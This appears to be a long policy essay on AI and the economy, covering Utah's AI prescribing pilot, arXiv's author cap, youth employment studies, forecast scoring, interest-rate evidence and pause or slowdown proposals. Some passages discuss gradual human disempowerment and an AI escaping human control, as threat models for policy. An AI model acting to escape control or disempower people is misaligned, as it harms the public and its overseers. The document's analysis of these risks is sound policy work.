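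In Utah, state regulators allowed an AI from Nolla Health to write first-time prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of supervision. A physician must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, a physician reviews the AI's decisions after they are made. Beyond that, a physician reviews only a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two other new pilots in the state, for prescription refills and for care plans in pelvic floor therapy.

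The stages depend on the number of patients so far, not the time elapsed. If 25 people sign up each day, the AI will reach its 500th patient in 20 days. A popular service can therefore become independent sooner than a better model that has no patients yet.

Five hundred patients is enough to detect common mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find no serious error in the first 100 cases, they can be 95 percent confident only that the true error rate is below about 3 percent. After 500 clean cases, that limit falls to about 0.6 percent. Showing with the same confidence that a harm affects fewer than one patient in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without a single case. Missing such a rare harm matters little for acne creams but would matter a great deal for blood thinners. Other states set their own rules and may want evidence from their own patients.

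The other case is the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journal review. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On October 1, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month and called this a stopgap response to AI.

arXiv's author cap took effect far sooner than most institutional reforms, but total submissions kept growing. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October. A limit per person can stop someone from posting twenty papers, but about 21,000 people posting two each would be enough to reach the October total. arXiv is short of moderators' time, which the cap doesn't increase. AI could do more of the screening,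 but scientists would have to accept its judgment of whose work deserves to appear.

Utah relaxed human supervision of AI as evidence accumulated, while arXiv restricted submitters because AI had made papers too easy to produce. Both changed a rule quickly but put off a harder question, so a new rule doesn't prove that an institution has finished adapting.

### When institutions no longer need people's work

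In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues worry about what happens once institutions have adapted to AI, whereas people who want its benefits usually worry that institutions will adapt too slowly. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because governments can't function without taxpayers, officials and soldiers, or firms without workers.

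If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, that dependence weakens. Institutions that keep relying on people fall behind those that don't, so even leaders who would prefer to keep people involved come under pressure to replace them. The changes also reinforce one another. When more income goes to the owners of AI, they can buy more political influence, which helps them secure laws that favour further automation. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose control of their societies in this way, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

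If a government taxes all income at the same rate, workers who receive 60 percent of national income provide 60 percent of the revenue. In the extreme scenario for 2030, both shares would fall to 45 percent. Under the premise, with widespread adoption, they could fall much further. Political scientists have long argued that governments with large oil revenues can neglect their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and AI could put many more governments in that position.

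The main reply is that people don't need to work to have power. They can still vote, own property and go to court. Pensioners do little paid work, but democratic governments rarely ignore them. People would also have AI of their own. If it did what they wanted, it could warn them when institutions were turning against them and help them respond. On this view, the real danger is AI that doesn't follow people's wishes, or AI that only a few people control.

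This reply is fairly convincing for a democracy in the early years of the change, when people still have their votes and their jobs, but it is weaker later on. Pensioners live in countries whose governments still need everyone else, and their right to vote is safe partly because officials, police and soldiers would refuse to help take it away. An AI adviser could tell every citizen that their influence was fading, but citizens would still have to act together against the organisations that gained from it. In countries without free elections, people have few other sources of power to fall back on.

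The obstacles that slow the adoption of AI can also protect people. A court that must use a human jury, or an army that needs soldiers who can refuse an order, still depends on people even after AI could do the work. Removing such a requirement can save time and money, but anyone who proposes it should also work out what power people would lose.

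## Comparing predictions with the evidence so far

Some forecasts about AI and work are now old enough to check, but checking them fairly is hard because anyone who looks at the data first can nearly always find something that fits a forecast. Suppose 20 unrelated economic series each have a 5 percent chance of an unusual movement in a given year. The chance that at least one moves unusually that year is 64 percent, even if AI affects none of them.

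### How to score a forecast

Whoever scores a forecast should therefore write down three things before looking at the results:

1. The quantity, preferably one that a statistical agency or research group publishes regularly.
2. The date by which it should change, and by how much.
3. The comparison group, meaning similar people or firms that AI should affect less.

The comparison group matters because many things affect an economy at once. If employment of young programmers falls by 5 percent, AI is one possible reason, but a weak economy is a more likely one if employment of young nurses falls by the same amount that year. When a forecast makes two claims, it also helps to score them separately. Geoffrey Hinton's warning about radiologists, for example, included one prediction about what the software could do and another about how many radiologists hospitals would want.

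In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". His prediction was broader than the premise because it included physical work. It failed, since in 1985 no machine could hold a conversation or drive a taxi through traffic.

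Employment figures couldn't have tested Simon's forecast, because it was about what machines would be able to do. He didn't expect lasting mass unemployment and thought people worried too much about automation. His mistake shows that a leading expert's confidence is weak evidence about when something will happen. We can learn much less from it about whether today's forecasts are wrong, since Simon had only a few primitive programs to extrapolate from. It would also have been wrong to conclude in 1985 that machines would never hold a conversation, since they now can.

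Dario Amodei's best-known forecast is harder to assess. In a May 2025 interview with the news site Axios, he predicted that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). He also warned that unemployment could reach 10 to 20 percent in one to five years.

| Forecast | Quantity | Due | Result so far |
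|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1965 | Machines able to do any human work | 1985 | Failed |
| Amodei, 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | By May 2030 | Not due; nobody publishes a count of these jobs |
| Amodei, 2025 | US unemployment of 10 to 20 percent | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | Not due; 4.0 percent in November 2026 |

The earliest date Amodei gave for high unemployment has passed without it, but the latest is more than three years away. In the recession that began in December 2007, unemployment took 22 months to rise from 5 to 10 percent. At that pace, unemployment could still be normal in the middle of 2028 and reach 10 percent by his last date. Strictly, a forecast that something "could" happen can't fail, so anyone scoring this one has to treat it as a prediction that high unemployment is probable, which may be more than Amodei meant.

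When Amodei repeated his forecast for entry-level jobs in January 2026, he again gave a range of one to five years, which moves the deadline eight months later. The forecast should be judged by its original deadline. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred, according to *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026).

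### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is already affecting employment comes from ADP, a payroll company that serves roughly one in six American workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use its monthly records of millions of people, most recently up to June 2026. They rank occupations by exposure to AI and compare how employment has changed in more and less exposed ones since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. They compare each age group separately because a slump in a whole occupation should also hurt its older workers.

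They find no widespread displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of workers the same age in less exposed occupations, compared with 15 percent in the data up to July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and base pay has barely responded. Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly for automation.

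The revised study also distinguishes between knowledge that people can learn from textbooks and knowledge they pick up through practice. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, reports that young workers lost ground in occupations that rely heavily on textbook knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew in occupations that rely more on knowledge from practice.

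A 19 percent gap can partly reflect growth in the less exposed occupations, so it doesn't mean that 19 percent of these young workers lost their jobs. If employment rose from 100 to 105 in the less exposed occupations and fell from 100 to 85 in the exposed ones, the gap would be 19 percent, and a quarter of the difference would come from growth. In the year to April 2026, employment of the youngest group fell by 3.8 percent in highly exposed occupations and grew by 2 percent in the least exposed, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *It's not going away*.

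The gap is the closest measure we have of whether Amodei's forecast about entry-level jobs is on track. It widened by four percentage points in 11 months. At that pace it would reach about 36 percent by May 2030, so it would have to widen almost twice as fast to reach 50 percent by then.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It remains when they exclude technology firms or control for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they account for education. Some of the divergence also began before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is larger in their ADP sample than in national surveys. The November 2025 version relied partly on comparing workers within the same firm. They report that, after improvements to the data, estimates from these comparisons still point the same way but depend more on the exact method.

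Like *Canaries*, *You're (not) Hired* finds fewer openings for young people. This Census Bureau paper, based on government records, finds that industries more exposed to AI hired fewer early-career workers, and that this holds across most sectors. But hiring seems to have fallen immediately after ChatGPT's release, which is odd because the model was then far too unreliable to replace many junior employees. Perhaps employers held back because they expected AI to improve, or perhaps something else began at about the same time. The paper also finds some evidence that hiring had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

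Remote work is the leading alternative to AI as an explanation for rising unemployment among young graduates. Managers find it harder to train people who work from home, so firms may prefer applicants who need less training. Unemployment among college graduates under 29 rose from an average of 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025. The Daily Upside's *Don't Blame AI for Youth Unemployment* cites an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that remote work explains 64 percent of the rise since the pandemic. That would be about 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points, leaving about 0.2 for AI and everything else. But the data stop in 2025, so they can't show what happened after AI agents became much better.

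The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is unlikely to be the cause because unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. This is a fair point about the general weakness, but some young people without degrees do have exposed jobs, such as in customer service. The November 2025 version of *Canaries* found a gap between more and less exposed occupations even among occupations that employ few graduates, where the gap extended to workers as old as 40.

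Evidence from other countries is also mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, mentions similar effects on the hiring of young exposed workers in the United Kingdom. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found essentially no effect on pay or hours by 2024, even though many of the workers used chatbots and said this saved them time. The study is good evidence that early chatbots changed little, but it predates agents that can finish a day's work by themselves.

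### The graduates of summer 2026

Fairlie and Wu asked whether new graduates were having unusual trouble finding work. They used the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They focused on June, July and August, when graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Comparing June with March would therefore show a rise that happens every year.

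Unemployment among young graduates was not significantly higher in the summer of 2026 than in the previous four summers. It also hadn't risen significantly compared with that of older graduates or of young people without degrees. The official rate leaves out anyone who hasn't looked for work in the past four weeks, so Fairlie and Wu added graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. This raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no unusual increase in 2026. They did find some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations that allow remote work.

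In June 2026, 5.7 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.1 percent of all workers, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026). The graduate figure covers a wider age range, up to 27, and a gap in a single month doesn't show what caused it.

Both studies can be right, partly because they measure different things. *Canaries* counts jobs in particular occupations, while Fairlie and Wu count people without work. A graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop widens the gap *Canaries* measures without adding to unemployment, and one who goes back to university leaves Fairlie and Wu's sample. Also, three of the four earlier summers Fairlie and Wu use for comparison came after ChatGPT's release, so if AI had already reduced hiring by then, their baseline includes part of its effect.

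An effect of the size reported in *Canaries* might also be too small for a household survey to detect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of every 100 graduates would normally work in exposed occupations, and that those occupations lose 5 percent of their young workers in a year, or two of the 40. If one of the two finds other work and the other becomes unemployed, the graduates' unemployment rate rises by one percentage point. Suppose also that a summer's surveys include 1,500 such graduates, of whom 7 percent are unemployed. A comparison with the average of four earlier summers would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points, which is larger than the one-point rise.

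The two results may also differ because ADP's customers don't represent the whole country, so the gap among all young Americans could be smaller than 19 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise this possibility. Together, the studies make a large rise in graduate unemployment by August 2026 unlikely, but a smaller change in the jobs graduates get is still quite possible.

### Growth, productivity and employment

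The latest official figures for the whole American economy are these:

| Measure | Latest figure | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, third quarter, annual rate | 4.3% | 2.2% in the second quarter |
| Growth in output per hour, third quarter, annual rate | 4.9% | 2.1% in the second quarter |
| Growth in output per hour over the past year | 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| Labour share, nonfarm business | 52.7% | The lowest since records began in 1947 |
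| Change in jobs, November | −6,000 | +63,000 a month in the third quarter |
| Unemployment rate, November | 4.0% | 4.1% in October |

The GDP figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The figures for output per hour and the labour share come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output per hour grew faster in the third quarter than at any time since 2020, but quarterly figures vary widely and officials often revise them. The first estimate of third-quarter growth was 3.6 percent (Mutikani, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, 2026). Growth of 2.4 percent over a full year is close to the long-run average.

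A longer comparison is more encouraging for people who expect AI to raise productivity. Output per hour has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019. But AI can't explain the whole improvement, because the first three years of the later period came before ChatGPT.

Some of the recent growth also comes from building AI, not from using it. In the first estimate for the third quarter, investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent, according to Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*. A new data centre adds to GDP while people are building it, even if nobody ever finds a profitable use for it. (Imported chips subtract from GDP, which offsets part of this.)

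The labour share has fallen, as forecasters of a large effect expect. But it had been falling for many years before ChatGPT, so the new low is weak evidence about AI. The new low also isn't comparable with the 60 percent in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, which use a different measure of the share.

*US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes one economist who called the jobs report "awesomely strong" and another who called it "shockingly weak". Unemployment fell even though employers cut jobs, because about 178,000 people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. The optimist's explanation was that nearly everyone who wants a job already has one. If so, AI isn't needed to explain slow job growth. But anyone who watches only the unemployment rate could miss workers who have given up looking.

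### Why calm figures settle so little

These figures are what one would expect if AI's effect is going to stay small. Unfortunately, they are also what one would expect early in a large change. Korinek and colleagues' three scenarios all start from the same point in mid-2026, when 1.4 percent of work tasks involved AI. If that share grows at a steady rate in each scenario, it follows these paths:

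| Share of work tasks that involve AI | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.4% | 1.9% | 2.6% | 4% |
| Substantial | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.8% | 12% |
| Extreme | 1.4% | 3.3% | 8.0% | 30% |

In mid-2027, even the extreme path is below the modest path's final level. A difference of one or two percent of work tasks would be almost impossible to see in GDP or unemployment. By mid-2028, the extreme path is three times as high as the modest one, and the difference should begin to show.

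How much the calm figures so far should change someone's mind depends on what they expected to see by now. Suppose someone thinks a small effect and a large one are equally likely, and gives calm figures in 2026 a 95 percent chance if the effect is small and an 85 percent chance if it is large. Seeing calm figures should raise their probability of a small effect only from 50 to 53 percent. But if they had expected a large effect to cause visible unemployment by now, and gave calm figures only a 10 percent chance in that case, their probability of a small effect should rise to 90 percent. So the evidence counts heavily against forecasts of mass unemployment by 2026 and hardly at all against forecasts for 2030.

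Believers and sceptics should both say now what evidence would change their minds. Otherwise, believers can excuse a lack of visible effects by saying every year that the change has only just begun, and sceptics can dismiss every change in employment as the result of interest rates or the pandemic.

### What to look for by the end of 2028

The thresholds below are rough judgments. A result between the two columns would leave the matter open.

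| Quantity | Now | Suggests a small effect | Suggests a large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations | 19% | Below 20% | Above 35% |
| The same gap for workers over 35 | None comparable | Below 2% | Above 5% |
| Unemployment in cognitive occupations, compared with other occupations | Normally lower | No change | Up by at least 2 points |
| Pay in cognitive occupations, compared with other occupations | Little sign of change | Within 1% of today's ratio | Down by at least 3% |
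| Yearly growth in output per hour, average for 2027 and 2028 | 2.4% | Below 2.5% | Above 3.5% |
| Labour share, nonfarm business | 52.7% | Above 52% | Below 50% |

If the first gap keeps widening at its recent pace, it will reach about 30 percent by the end of 2028, so a figure above 35 percent would mean that the change had sped up. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* tracks employment by age and exposure, so anyone can use it to follow the first two rows. The second row is more informative about the premise, because an AI that outperformed people at virtually all cognitive tasks could also do the work of older employees, though some senior staff might keep their jobs because of their authority. Lichtenberg reports that employment of workers aged 31 to 34 fell by 1.7 percent in a year while that of workers aged 35 to 40 grew by 2 percent, so it is worth watching whether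 the decline spreads to older workers.

The unemployment and pay rows compare cognitive occupations with other occupations because an ordinary recession would hurt both. If unemployment rises just as much among builders and waiters as among accountants, AI probably isn't the main cause. In the substantial scenario, pay in cognitive occupations falls about 6 percent relative to other pay by 2030, so a fall of 3 percent would be roughly on course.

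Productivity is the weakest test in the table, although commentators pay it a lot of attention. If quarterly growth rates normally vary by about 2.5 percentage points around their average and each quarter is independent, a two-year average has a standard error of 0.9 points, and a true acceleration of one point would take about six years to establish with reasonable confidence. Two years of growth above 3.5 percent would therefore be suggestive but would need support from evidence in other rows of the table.

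The results could also confirm part of Amodei's forecast and contradict the rest. If the gap for young workers passed 35 percent while nothing else changed, AI would have closed off many entry-level jobs without transforming the economy.

### Asking economists and forecasters

Another check is to ask specialists how fast the economy would grow *if* AI progressed very quickly. This separates their views about the technology from their views about its effects. In work published in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI specialists and experienced forecasters questions like this. Even assuming rapid progress, the typical economist expected annual growth of only about 3 to 4 percent. That would be a historic improvement on 2 percent, but far below the 15.4 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario.

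Such surveys are a useful check on the assumption that superhuman AI would obviously cause explosive growth. Most economists evidently expect bottlenecks and slow adoption to matter a lot. But nobody has experience of an economy with superhuman AI, so respondents may fall back on the growth rates they know. Those who find the stated progress absurd may also answer about something weaker, such as a very good chatbot. The 69-year gap between AI researchers' answers about tasks and their answers about occupations shows how unstable answers to such questions can be.

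Also, no one can score a conditional forecast if the condition never comes true. Surveys would be more useful if they also asked each respondent about quantities that will be known in a year or two, such as those in the table above. Readers could then give more weight to respondents whose near-term forecasts had been right.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be more reliable than survey answers. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if markets expected AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to save, so rates would be high in that case too.

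A standard formula in economics gives the size of the effect:

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth + yearly risk of extinction

Here γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With impatience at 1 percent, γ at 1, growth at 2 percent and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3 percent. If growth rises to 10 percent, the rate becomes 11 percent. *Pricing Transformative AI*, a 2025 paper, makes the same point about US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

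Long-term interest rates are the most relevant because they reflect what investors expect over decades. In 2025 the 30-year inflation-protected Treasury bond yielded around 2.5 percent, up from below zero in 2021. The increase is in the predicted direction, but the level is about what the formula gives for ordinary growth, and government borrowing and the end of very loose monetary policy can explain much of the rise. In December 2026, Mutikani reported that the Federal Reserve was about to raise its overnight rate to between 4 and 4.25 percent. With inflation at 3.7 percent, that is only about half a percent in real terms, and this short-term rate reflects current inflation more than growth in the 2030s.

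Chow and colleagues think long-term interest rates could be low either because transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or because markets are badly wrong about how soon it will arrive. Markets could be wrong because few investors may have thought seriously about superhuman AI, and those who have may not want to wait years for a bet against bonds to pay off.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that the effect on interest rates depends on the kind of growth AI brings. If AI mostly made existing goods cheaper, money would matter less to people in the future. But if it invented treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them, which would push rates down.

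Competition for wealth could push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which people expect that whoever is rich when transformative AI arrives will control more of it. In the model, one-year interest rates rise to between 10 and 16 percent, compared with about 3 percent without this competition. Actual rates are far below that, so either investors don't expect transformative AI soon or they don't expect wealth to give them more control over it.

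Even if markets are perfectly rational, long-term interest rates are weak evidence about whether investors see a moderate chance of transformation. Suppose growth might jump from 2 to 10 percent after ten years and stay there. If investors were certain of this, the formula would put the 30-year rate at 8.3 percent. If they gave it a 50 percent chance, the rate would be 4.7 percent, and with a 10 percent chance it would be only 3.3 percent, barely above the normal 3 percent. The rate rises so little because a bond's payout is worth most to people in the futures where they are poorer, so those futures count most toward its price. A long-term rate of 2.5 percent is decent evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is likely within ten years, but they could still give it a 10 percent chance.

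## Deciding whether a forecast justifies urgent policy

Even a 10 percent chance of explosive growth can be enough to act on. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, and the insurance isn't a mistake if no fire happens. Similarly, someone who thinks superhuman AI probably won't arrive soon can still want governments to start preparing.

The argument for urgent policy consists of four claims:

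1. A fast transition is likely enough to be worth preparing for.
2. It would do great harm to an unprepared country.
3. Preparing takes longer than the warning would last.
4. Acting early would prevent some of the harm.

All four claims have to be true, but people argue mostly about the first. The one about warning time deserves more attention because it is true of some policies and false of others. Amodei (2026) points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to change beyond recognition. Yet in March 2020 Congress agreed within weeks on extra payments for unemployed people, though delivering the money was harder. Anthropic (2026) notes in an economic policy framework from June that many state unemployment systems were overwhelmed by applications, took months to set up emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper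 payments. So Congress could probably wait to vote on extra payments until people needed them, but states have to replace their old computer systems in advance.

### How likely is likely enough

A measure is worth its cost if

chance of the loss × size of the loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of the measure

Suppose a fast transition would cost a country 10 percent of its GDP, and a measure costing 0.1 percent of GDP would prevent a tenth of that loss. If the loss were certain, the measure would save 1 percent of GDP, ten times its cost. It therefore breaks even when the chance of the loss is 10 percent. In the United States, where GDP is about $31 trillion, the government would spend $31 billion for a chance to save $310 billion.

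Someone who put the chance at 60 percent, and lowers it to 20 percent after a disappointing year, should still support this measure. To defeat the argument, a sceptic has to show that the chance is below 10 percent or that one of the other numbers is wrong. The other numbers are often easier to attack:

| Cost of the measure | Share of the loss prevented | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
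| 0.01% of GDP | A tenth | 1% |
| 0.1% of GDP | A tenth | 10% |
| 0.1% of GDP | A fiftieth | 50% |
| 1% of GDP | A tenth | 100% |

Nobody knows what share of the loss from a fast transition any policy would prevent. The available evidence is mixed and comes from ordinary unemployment. Wage insurance, for example, tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a worse-paid one. Anthropic cites American research in which it got more people back to work and paid for itself, but less encouraging results from Canada and Germany. If such conflicting results lowered the estimated share from a tenth to a fiftieth, that would matter as much as a fivefold drop in the probability of a fast transition.

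The cost and the loss also have to cover the same period. Suppose the measure costs 0.1 percent of GDP every year for ten years, but the loss is 10 percent of a single year's GDP. The total cost is then 1 percent of a year's GDP, and the measure pays only if the loss is certain.

The formula is much less useful for losses that have no obvious price. If human extinction is counted as the loss of a million years' GDP, even a probability too small to estimate can justify almost any measure. The measure might also make some other remote disaster slightly more likely, for example by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. It makes more sense to ask whether the measure would lower the total risk, and to rely only on probabilities large enough to estimate.

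### What the sum leaves out

The calculation assumes that the government must decide now. If it can wait and learn more, waiting has a value of its own.

Suppose a policy costs 0.1 percent of GDP and would prevent a loss of 1 percent of GDP that has a 15 percent chance of happening. Acting now prevents an expected loss of 0.15 percent, for a net gain of 0.05 percent. Now suppose that in a year everyone will know whether the loss is coming. A government that waits will pay for the policy only if the loss is coming. If the policy still works as well by then, the expected gain from waiting is 0.135 percent of GDP, nearly three times the gain from acting now. But if the delay makes the policy 60 percent less effective, the expected gain from waiting is only 0.045 percent, and acting now is slightly better.

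A government that waited a year, until mid-2027, for figures on GDP and unemployment would learn very little, because Korinek and colleagues' modest and extreme scenarios would still look much the same in those figures. It could learn more by tracking what AI can do and how many firms rely on it, if somebody collects the data.

Governments should also be more careful with measures that are hard to undo. Congress can repeal a tax or end a payment, but if it closes a company, it can't easily reassemble the research group. Waiting can also allow permanent harm, because no law can recall a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it. Governments therefore have reason to be cautious about both acting and waiting, and to favour measures that keep both options open.

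The measure may also do harm if the forecast is wrong. Suppose the measure in the example would slow useful medical research, costing a further 0.2 percent of GDP if no transition came. The chance of the loss would then have to exceed 25 percent instead of 10 percent. A false alarm can also make people ignore the next warning. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei complains that some of the loudest people in 2023 and 2024 called for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them, and says a backlash was bound to follow.

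These considerations conflict in what scholars call the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei says Anthropic faced this dilemma in 2023 and 2024. The company feared that early legislation would create pointless paperwork and miss the main dangers, so it decided to support transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Such laws place little burden on developers and help governments learn more while they wait. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks had become clear enough to justify binding rules like those for aircraft, under which a government could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model.

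In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, so that the world would have the option of more time. They did not ask for the slowdown itself. A moderately probable forecast is enough to justify such a request, since developing the tools commits nobody to using them.

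### Five proposals and a thirty-year transition

One way to test how much a proposal depends on a forecast is to ask whether it would still make sense if the transition took thirty years. The transition could take that long because AI improved so slowly that it didn't surpass people until the 2050s, or because AI surpassed people within a few years but firms and institutions took decades to adopt it. The reason matters because an AI that escaped human control could do enormous damage before most firms had started using it.

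The most drastic proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. Companies that tried would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving the company, and individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models.

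The case for the ban doesn't depend on how soon superintelligence could arrive, because if it is too dangerous to build, it will still be too dangerous in 2056. But the pause makes sense only if dangerous systems could arrive before the agency is ready. If setting up the agency took two years and superintelligence were thirty years away, the pause would achieve very little.

The bill's definition is a bigger weakness. It covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range" of tasks, or that a developer could easily modify to do so. This is a much lower bar than matching humans on virtually all cognitive tasks, and the definition doesn't specify which humans. On a loose reading, some of today's models already qualify. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes the ban as permanent. A later Congress could repeal it, but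 the agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, so an overly broad definition could do damage that repeal wouldn't fix.

The AI Futures Project wants a pause to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that AI companies should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, and that the two countries should then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and was determined to race, American companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland thinks learning how to build superintelligence safely will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

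This proposal depends heavily on the group's forecast of superhuman AI researchers in 2027. If such AI were thirty years away, companies could keep working while governments negotiated, and safety researchers would have the extra years anyway. But slow adoption wouldn't weaken the case, because the danger Lifland fears comes from the AI companies' own research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) prefers slowing AI development to pausing it, which he calls "infeasible and undesirable." He proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, independent evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to control the overall pace. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, in which a company couldn't use a much more capable new model to develop its successors. Anthropic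 has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment and delayed training its next model by six weeks.

Lifland estimates how much time these steps would gain:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day waiting period | About 2 months for superhuman AI researchers, 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
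| Six-week delay to one training run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |

The six-week delay gains so little because the company's other research continues. These numbers are very uncertain, and the group's recent modelling has a poor record, but they suggest that Amodei's speed limit would be too weak for someone who thinks safety requires years of extra work. If AI took thirty years, a delay of a few months would hardly matter. Testing and auditing would still be sensible, as they are for aircraft, which have improved gradually for decades.

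In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) classify responses by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects on society. Many AI company heads take the potential seriously but give the obstacles little weight. So do some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI down as the main way to stay safe. Other people take the obstacles seriously but want to protect existing professions and procedures from AI.

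The three researchers want high scores on both. For example, they argue that someone who points out that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs should also ask how to speed them up. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they want defences that don't depend on every developer being careful. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected of these defences.

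Kapoor and Narayanan expect institutions to determine how fast change happens, as they did in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, so they have in mind something close to a thirty-year transition. Their programme would be useful at almost any speed, since better drug trials and stronger defences against cyberattacks are worth having regardless. It would be least adequate if AI improved as fast as Lifland expects, because reforming institutions takes years and resilience may not help much against a system that people can't control. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that this is imminent, partly because expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research.

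Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, have concentrated on jobs. *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects will be uneven and therefore call for targeted, adaptive policies instead of sweeping intervention. The more ambitious *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts the policy options into four groups. "Brakes" slow the automation of jobs, "steers" influence what workers and employers choose, "buffers" protect people who lose income, and "shifts" change things like the length of the working week or who owns the wealth that AI creates.

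Training more nurses and skilled tradespeople would be worthwhile even without an AI transition, because the United States is short of both. Targeted policy would work best in a slow transition, because officials could see which occupations were shrinking and help workers move into others. If AI affected nearly all cognitive work at once, there would be little point in retraining an accountant as a financial analyst. Anthropic similarly concedes that retraining and job matching might not restore full employment if AI could substitute for people across most of the economy.

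| Proposal | If AI itself takes thirty years | If AI comes soon but adoption takes thirty years |
|---|---|---|
| Ban and pause (Sanders and Casar) | The ban makes sense, the pause doesn't | Both still make sense |
| Immediate pause, then a deal with China (Lifland) | Only the negotiations make sense | Makes sense |
| Testing and a speed limit (Amodei) | Testing makes sense, the speed limit does little | Makes sense |
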